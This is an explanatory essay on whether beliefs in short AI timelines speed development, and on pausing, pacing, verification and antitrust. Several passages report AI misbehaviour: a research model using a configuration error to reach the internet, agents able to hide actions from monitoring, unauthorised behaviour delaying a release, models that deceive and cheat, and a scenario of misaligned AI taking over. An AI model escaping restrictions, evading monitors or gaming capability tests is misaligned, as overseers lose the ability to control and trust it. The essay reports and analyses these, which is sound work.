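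Their model also allows an outcome in which the leading state pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This supports the worry that rivals may not match a state's restraint. Overall, the paper argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Dung co-wrote this paper and the two with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

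### Which disagreements are about facts?

The most important factual question is how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says this would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development immediately and seriously try to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing. Both he and Amodei want to keep China from winning such a race, and they disagree mainly about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe.

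Better evidence could narrow the disagreements about whether China would respond to restraint, whether inspectors could catch cheating, and how long a dictatorship backed by superintelligence would last. Some of that evidence may come too late to help, since nobody can test a method for controlling superintelligence on a real system until one exists.

Evidence can't settle how much worse extinction would be than permanent dictatorship. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*'s warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it would be "Better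 to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. His colleagues never had to make that choice because they calculated that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

People also disagree about whose losses should count. A government concerned only with its own survival may consider foreign domination as bad as human extinction, since it would lose everything either way. For most people, who live in neither the United States nor China, extinction would be far worse, and they would bear the risk of a race they did not choose.

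## Do beliefs in short timelines make timelines shorter?

Developers who believe forecasts of short timelines could bring the arrival of AGI forward, because they also decide how much to spend on AI and how soon to release it. The argument for haste treats the arrival of AGI as a date they can only prepare for.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. He defined it as a false belief about a situation that comes true because people act on it. In his example, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

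Belief in short timelines fits this definition only loosely. A forecast of AGI by 2030 may be correct from the start, and belief won't bring AGI closer if the current approach can't produce it at all. But if the approach can, people who expect AGI in 2030 may spend enough to build it in 2028. They might also become alarmed and slow down, which would help make the forecast wrong.

### From forecasts to money

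Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, has been unusually open about how forecasts affect his spending. On a call with investors in October 2025, transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), he said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in seven or more. He wanted Meta to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready if the most optimistic were right. A month earlier, he had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that planning for superintelligence in five years and seeing it arrive in three would be worse (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

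Building early can make sense for Zuckerberg even if he thinks superintelligence will probably come late. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds early and superintelligence comes late, and loses $1 trillion (an invented figure) if it builds late and superintelligence comes early. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of an early arrival is above one in six. People can therefore spend heavily because of a forecast they think is probably wrong.

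Meta's capital spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment in them, was $72.2 billion in 2025. The company now expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. Not all of the increase buys more computing power. Gerut (2026) reported that Meta gave higher component prices as one reason for raising its forecast in April.

Belief in short timelines also affects hiring. Siegler quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence will be ready in two to three years, and that anyone who believes this will pay whatever it takes for the strongest team. But experienced AI researchers are scarce, so in the short run a hiring spree mostly moves them between companies. Meta speeds up by recruiting someone from OpenAI, but this slows OpenAI down. High pay takes several years to bring more people into the field.

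Companies that train frontier models without a large existing business to fund them had to persuade investors before they had much revenue. Anthropic did so in 2023 by predicting that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch. It spent $433 million on computing that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By then customers were paying for part of the computing, but investors who expected an ordinary software business might not have funded the early models that won those customers.

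### How much time does the money save?

Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows fourfold each year. It then doubles every six months, so a company that doubles its budget today reaches any given level of training compute about six months sooner. In general, if training compute grows *g*-fold each year and a company multiplies its budget by *m*, it reaches each level 12 × log *m* / log *g* months sooner.

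| Yearly growth in training compute | Budget doubled | Budget multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 17 months |

The bottom row shows the current rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this comes from higher spending, with training costs growing about 3.5-fold a year. Most of the rest comes from chips that provide more computing power per dollar.

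A one-time doubling of training compute puts a company five months ahead of its old schedule, but that lead doesn't grow afterward. A lasting increase in the growth rate matters more. Training compute takes 6.3 years to grow a thousandfold if it triples each year and 4.3 years if it grows fivefold each year, so investors who sustain the faster rate bring that level forward by two years.

These dates are for compute, and capability may not follow the same schedule. Doubling a budget buys less than twice the compute if it drives up the price of chips, and a company may use the chips to serve customers instead of training a larger model. Better methods also raise capability. The 14-point yearly rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began when companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Models without that kind of training improved by only 6 points a year. The score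 has risen by a steady number of points while training compute has multiplied, which suggests that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last, though points on an index are not a natural unit of intelligence.

### How one release hurries the next

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the closest parallel in this history to Merton's bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank was insolvent made it fail. OpenAI reportedly hurried the launch because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. The mistaken belief that a race to release chatbots had begun helped to start one, and Anthropic and Google both released theirs within four months of OpenAI's launch.

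OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. According to an account quoted in Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had launched. Some of those who knew bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days.

SiliconANGLE (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that Google's leaders treated a perceived threat to the company's search business as a "code red". In January 2023 the Times described a Google presentation on how to respond. The company planned a "Green Lane" that would push the employees who reviewed its AI for fairness and ethics to approve products faster, and it would "recalibrate" how much risk it took in releasing them.

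According to Fortune (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the company would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway. He said Google had held back because its version still had a lot of issues. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out. If Pichai is right, OpenAI may have changed Google's priorities and tolerance for risk more than it changed the date of Google's first chatbot. Three years later, OpenAI declared its own "code red" over Google's Gemini.

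Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI had already delayed the model for safety work, but it did not wait the extra six months.

Releases have since become more frequent. GPT-4 Turbo followed GPT-4 by eight months, and GPT-4o came six months after that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI had published tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models "every couple of weeks" that make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous. Carroll wrote this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees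 of frontier companies.

Release intervals are a poor measure of progress, because companies can split the same improvement into more versions. Epoch AI's scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year, which fits that explanation. Amodei thinks progress has become much faster since the summer, but a trend fitted to two years of scores would hardly show a change that recent.

### Putting AI to work on AI research

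A company that expects recursive self-improvement has a reason to use its best models on its own research before anyone else does. OpenAI has turned its belief about timing into a work plan, with a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's staff ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents handled much of that work.

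People still do much of the research. In more than half of the successful agent runs that lasted four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once. Running more experiments also doesn't speed up progress proportionally, since many fail or tell researchers little. But belief in short timelines probably affects the speed of progress most directly through the decision to run research agents. The company could rent out the same computers or use them to answer customers, so executives must believe the research will pay off soon.

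### Do governments copy each other's alarm?

Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason. Within about a year, the United States and Britain had started their own programmes, partly because they feared falling behind. In February 2025, weeks after OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre plan at the White House, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment and called it France's equivalent of Stargate.

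Kannegieter compares claims that AGI is imminent with the domino theory, the Cold War idea that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. American leaders who believed the theory went to war in Vietnam. Kannegieter worries that believing in a deadline would lead governments to nationalise AI companies or exclude foreign researchers, which could hold back the work needed to make AI safe.

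It is harder to show that governments' alarm has brought AGI closer. Companies pay for most of the computing power in the United States, and China has responded to American talk of a race mainly by trying to make its own chips. US government orders to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres could have a larger effect, but mostly on capacity that opens several years from now.

### Would companies have spent the money anyway?

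*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results. Amazon and Google, which together account for more than half of the investment expected for the year, never mentioned it.

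Google and Microsoft have ordinary commercial reasons to build. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Even Zuckerberg now talks more about revenue. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he defended his spending mainly by pointing to better advertising, agents for people and businesses, and offers from other companies to rent Meta's computers. Meta's advertising revenue had risen 27% in a year.

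This is a strong objection to any claim that forecasts of AGI caused the boom. But Amazon and Google also rent computers to Anthropic, whose leaders expect very powerful AI soon, so some of the demand they are meeting depends on that belief. The four companies are also spending well beyond what is comfortable for a business that only follows its customers. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after such investments, fell 70% in a year and was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

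Profit probably explains most of the spending by the cloud companies, while belief in AGI matters more to the frontier companies that rent from them. If belief accounts for half of a frontier company's training budget, then without it the company would be about five months behind where it is now, at current growth rates. If belief accounts for nine-tenths, the company would be 17 months behind. Those delays are significant if AGI is two to three years away, as Hassabis expects, but they are too small for belief to have turned a long timeline into a short one. The effect would be larger if belief had also raised the growth rate for many years.

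### Limits on how fast money can work

A large new data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Someone who became convinced today that AGI was two years away could not bring it forward by ordering a new data centre. They could only reassign existing computers or outbid someone else for chips. Even rich buyers have to wait for suppliers. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

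Chips are another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows about 5 times a year. The leading companies can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it. If they used 10% of the supply and doubled their share every year, they would reach 80% after three years and could not double it again. Epoch AI thinks total chip production could limit the top companies' growth within a few years, which might slow progress. Developers have also increased compute by training each generation of models for longer, but Epoch AI expects this to stop helping around 2027, when runs reach about nine months.

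The supply of computing power responds to excitement about AI, though with a delay. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the amount of computing power added each quarter grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Chipmakers and data-centre builders could not sustain that rate, but the surge is some of the best evidence that a successful release speeds up investment.

Excitement about AI can also delay progress. The Japanese project of the 1980s missed its most ambitious goals, and by the end of the decade companies and governments had cut their AI funding in what researchers call an AI winter. Zuckerberg thinks it "quite possible" that AI is a bubble now (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). If investors lost confidence before AGI arrived, frontier companies would struggle to pay for larger models, and AGI could come later than it would have with steadier growth. The data center buildings would remain,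 but Google expects its servers to last only about six years.

Forecasters may also be following the trend rather than driving it. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in 2026, it cited new test results from recent models and an updated version of the test. Its published dates seem to have little direct effect on companies' budgets. Before that update, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder roughly two and a half years later than in his best-known scenario, but the big technology companies went on to increase their spending. Beliefs about timelines could still affect spending, since the companies may trust their own forecasts more.

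### OpenAI's case for starting early

In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI argued that short timelines might be safer than long ones. It wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff. One reason was that starting early would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stockpile of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use.

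If researchers stopped work on AGI for ten years while the computing power a dollar buys kept growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, the same budget would buy about 54 times as much when they resumed. A developer who then found the right method could immediately train far more capable models, and society would have no time to adjust. If developers instead use all the computing power they can afford as they go along, they can't make each large advance until they have more chips, so people see the weaker versions first and can learn from their failures.

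The argument assumes that the stockpile of chips would keep growing even if AI developers stopped buying them. That was more plausible when AI developers mostly used chips designed for video games. Much of the recent improvement comes from chips made for AI, which manufacturers would have less reason to develop without those buyers. A ten-year halt would probably leave a much smaller stockpile than the calculation suggests.

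OpenAI then set out to increase the supply of chips. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories and related projects. OpenAI later said it would invest $500 billion with partners in Stargate, its network of data centres, according to Fortune (2025). If OpenAI's main worry had been that too many chips would be available when AGI arrived, it would have had little reason to pay for more.

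Computers that serve customers today could run automated researchers next week if somebody found a much better method, so it wouldn't be enough for OpenAI to answer that its chips never pile up because it uses them as soon as it gets them. Epoch AI also finds that the leading frontier companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power. The build-out may therefore make a sudden jump larger and bring it closer. Starting research early guards against stockpiled chips, but that doesn't justify building the stockpile faster.

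The same essay said that short timelines seemed easier to coordinate, and that OpenAI would change its release plans if the dangers, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI published it less than three months after ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red".

### Do forecasts like "AI 2027" hasten what they warn of?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told in dated episodes. An American company automates AI research in 2027, and competition with China tempts it to continue despite signs that its AI is misaligned. In one ending the company continues and the AI kills everyone, while in the other it slows down and humans keep control.

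Saffron Huang, a researcher, called attempts to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that the scenario's detail and its authors' credentials made the near future look basically inevitable, as quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, though the authors had written in a footnote that they hoped the scenario would not come true. If people think the outcome is settled, they have less reason to try to change it, and companies have more reason to try to reach it first.

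Kokotajlo takes part of this criticism seriously. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, he said he worried that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitch decks to raise money and go faster. He also expected them to use it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or a less careful competitor. He was less worried that AI models would learn to take over from reading the story in their training data. He said that an AI that would take over because of a story shouldn't be trusted even after the company removed the story.

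He gave two answers to the charge that he was speeding up the race. He thought companies would find another excuse without his scenario, so he doubted that it made much difference to their fundraising or conduct. He also thought the benefits of warning people were well worth the risk. He compared staying silent to being on a bus heading for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver hit the accelerator, when the best hope was to get the driver to brake.

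The record supports his first answer fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arguments years before *AI 2027* was published. His answers are consistent only if the scenario affects other readers more than the companies. That is plausible, because people at the companies already expected something like it and most officials did not. But an official who reads about a race with China may decide to try to win it, and Aschenbrenner's essays used a similar forecast to argue for doing so.

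Kokotajlo has since tried to make the intended lesson clearer. A July 2026 report he worked on recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei and Pachocki signed that month, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Its signatories were worried because AI companies believed they might be close to automating that research, so a belief in short timelines can also lead people to seek ways to slow down. But no company wanted to slow down alone, and the signatories' employers kept developing AI.

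## If timelines are short, what can be done instead of racing?

A forecast that AGI is near can also be a reason to slow down. If researchers need five years to learn how to control AGI and it is two years away, they are three years short, and racing makes the shortfall worse. This argument assumes that people would use the extra time to make AI safer. Most versions also depend on how rivals act.

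### Ways to gain time

A company can stop building frontier models without anyone's permission. But if its rivals carry on, this delays them only by the time its own work would have saved them. People who favour a company stopping even if others don't hope that the shock would persuade governments and other companies to act.

A company that is ahead can instead use its lead to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader adds precautions until its nearest rival is about to overtake it. But leads are short. Amodei puts the usual gap between American frontier companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One company might therefore have a month or two for extra safety work, while the American companies together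 could take half a year or more before a Chinese developer caught up. They could use up this lead only once, and they would have to guess how long it was.

Under pacing, every developer keeps working but accepts the same limit, such as a waiting period after each new model. No company loses its place, so each gives up much less than it would by stopping. But the limit has to cover all close competitors, and each needs a way to check that the others are keeping to it.

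A verified agreement between governments would also include China. It would require the most from rivals, who would have to let someone check what they are doing. It is also the only option here that could last longer than the American lead without giving up that lead, which matters to people like Lifland who think alignment will take many years.

### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Scientific American reported that the company suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

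The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. At one count, 1,171 people had signed it, including senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked only for the American government to help develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, not for anyone to slow down yet.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. This is a good reason to sign in a trust dilemma. Researchers who privately want a slower pace learn little about their rivals if everyone keeps quiet, but they can see which of them signed a public list. Still, employees don't set their companies' budgets, and signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a delay.

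Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the recent acceleration, his reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
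2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is "legally challenging".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step straight away. The other two depend on other people.

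Amodei still sees little sense in the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from them.

This argument implies that a month's delay is worth more the closer AI gets to being dangerous, as long as developers stop before it is too late. It is convincing about laboratory research but less convincing about government, because officials could have spent the years since 2023 developing the inspection tools that the July signatories said the world still lacked.

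### Altman's reply, the accord and the hotline

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that putting more effort into safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

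The White House accord of 29 September adopted part of Amodei's first step through voluntary audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

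That month the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments that are used to reporting accidents to each other may also find it easier to negotiate limits, though a hotline itself doesn't slow anyone down or check what they are building.

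### What Anthropic promised in November

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, which proposes an American law based on five principles. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

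Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have used it for years for routine work such as writing code to filter data.

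Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The difference between 14 and 90 days is large if AI is improving itself. According to ABC News, the evaluator METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The table shows what a wait would do if all progress stopped during it. It assumes, with invented numbers, that one generation of models used to take eight months and now takes four.

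| Wait after each model | Time per generation | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | None |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| 60 days | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 7.0 months | 18 months |

Over six model generations, the wait Amodei proposes for the law would add up to roughly the extra year or two he hopes for, while the one Anthropic has adopted would add far less. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous model, which might be nearly as good.

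Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

Outsiders can't easily assess a delay like this. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That may matter more than the six weeks, since a delay helps only if people use the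 time.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice since the July attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, then restarted part of the work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. According to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Altman said that the pause would affect later releases and that he still expected to launch new models soon.

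Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the pause began.

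OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out within seven weeks.

These decisions were costly. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, Yicai reported. It was also losing ground to Anthropic. Its second-quarter revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. But OpenAI paused to repair its defences after its models had escaped or had neared a dangerous level of hacking ability, and any company might have to do that in a race. Anthropic's November delay is closer to pacing,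 because nothing had gone wrong.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

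That is a stronger principle than anything in Amodei's essay, but the post leaves out most of what would make it work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expected agreement to be difficult.

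### Is it far too little?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September plan amounted to slowing down to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that humans lose control after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay the disaster by 84 days.

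Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This puts him on one side of a debate AI safety writers began in November about whether companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his argument.

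One of StanislavKrym's readers defends Anthropic by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of coming first, the overall chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. If it stops, the chance falls to 60%. Stopping is therefore better only if it alarms the remaining companies into being careful enough to raise the chance of things going well above 68%.

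So the dispute depends largely on how much awareness a company would raise by stopping. If the company with perhaps the best model shut down its training and said why, governments might respond within weeks. Or they might just conclude that one competitor had dropped out. Häggström's principle avoids this calculation, but it would require a company to stop even if it was sure that a more reckless one would then win.

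### Does slowing down help China?

The opposite complaint is that any delay gives China time to catch up. Partly for this reason, the Trump administration has been reluctant to slow the companies down. Kupor said "we need to win" two months after the accord, when the heads of both leading companies were calling for a slower pace.

If Amodei is right that the lead is six to 12 months, a short delay can't do much damage. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed and relied entirely on their own discoveries. A year's delay would use up all of it. American companies could accept the shorter delay without China's agreement, but for the longer one they would need its cooperation or some other way to hold it back.

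Amodei wants to hold China back through export controls. Mowshowitz notes that the November essay supports three bills on chips and chipmaking, and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If the controls work, they give American companies more time to work on safety. But they also make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown is meant to protect everyone. Chinese commentators had already read the September essay as an attempt to hold their country back.

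### Commercial motives and antitrust law

Some critics think the companies want a slowdown because it would be good for business. The software developer Manton Reece, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), called it "pretty convenient" to have competitors pause when Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in and would keep earning during the pause. Yicai quoted a reader who responded to OpenAI's August announcement by wondering whether safety pauses would become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

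These suspicions are reasonable but don't fit all the evidence. A leader gains from a pause that binds everyone, but Anthropic's six-week delay binds only Anthropic. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's rise may have other causes, but it is some evidence that a company can wait six weeks without its share price falling, which weakens the excuse that investors won't accept a delay.

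Antitrust law exists partly because competitors often have selfish reasons to agree to hold back. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic and OpenAI can each decide alone to delay a model, but if they agree with each other to do so, they limit what customers can buy, much as a cartel does when its members agree to produce less.

AI companies that agree to slow down for safety could still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A safety agreement between AI companies would differ in important ways, and companies in many industries write safety standards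 together. But agreeing on how fast to improve their main product is much riskier legally, and a company's lawyers might advise against even discussing release dates with a rival.

Constantin reported in September that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver, and that companies had nobody to ask for one in Europe. A narrow waiver could let companies agree on waiting periods while forbidding them to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. A law that required every company to wait the same amount of time would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

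### How could anyone check?

Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining is fairly easy to verify, provided the evaluator knows about all the company's data centres. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a large share of a company's chips for months. An evaluator with an employee's access could see which jobs are running, and an outsider could compare those jobs with electricity use and with what the company pays for computers.

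The 14-day wait is harder to check. An evaluator could read the records of who used the new model and for what, but would have to judge whether each use was "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. The purpose might be unclear if, for example, an engineer asked the new model to fix slow software that both safety and capabilities researchers use. With thousands of agents at work, evaluators could examine only a sample of these uses.

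They would also need records they could trust. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this. If agents can hide what they do from their own developer, the developer can't honestly assure a rival that it is keeping its promise.

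OpenAI's idea of capability limits requires a measure of capability. The company favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 1 / 0.25 = 4. At 50% it is 2, so lower is better. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word. Pachocki proposed this measure in November and published OpenAI's scores.

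Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and the result is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same test. But developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from that kind of training, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss it. A model may also have been trained on the test text, and a company near the limit could deliberately submit a worse version of its model. Evaluators would therefore have to keep the test secret and choose the model themselves.

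Anthropic's comparison with missile treaties is only partly useful for agreements between countries. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could visit bases and watch the other side destroy its weapons. But nobody can be sure that a developer has destroyed every copy of a model, because a model is only a file. Inspectors would do better to count chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make, and to monitor the largest data centres.

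Such checks needn't catch every violation immediately. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, a six-month run would have a 74% chance of being found before it finished, while a six-week run would have a 28% chance. The tools the July signatories asked for would therefore be much more useful against big, slow violations than against a breakthrough that needs little computing power.

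### What does a delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If superintelligence would bring such cures, every year of delay means some people die before they arrive. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive.

As a rough test, suppose safe superintelligence would save nearly everyone still living, but there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone instead. If 0.75% of people die each year, waiting a year would lower existing people's average chance of survival from 85% by about 0.6 percentage points. The wait is worth it for them if it lowers the risk from 15% to less than about 14.4%. If safety work could lower the risk to 10%, they would have a better chance of survival even after a seven-year delay.

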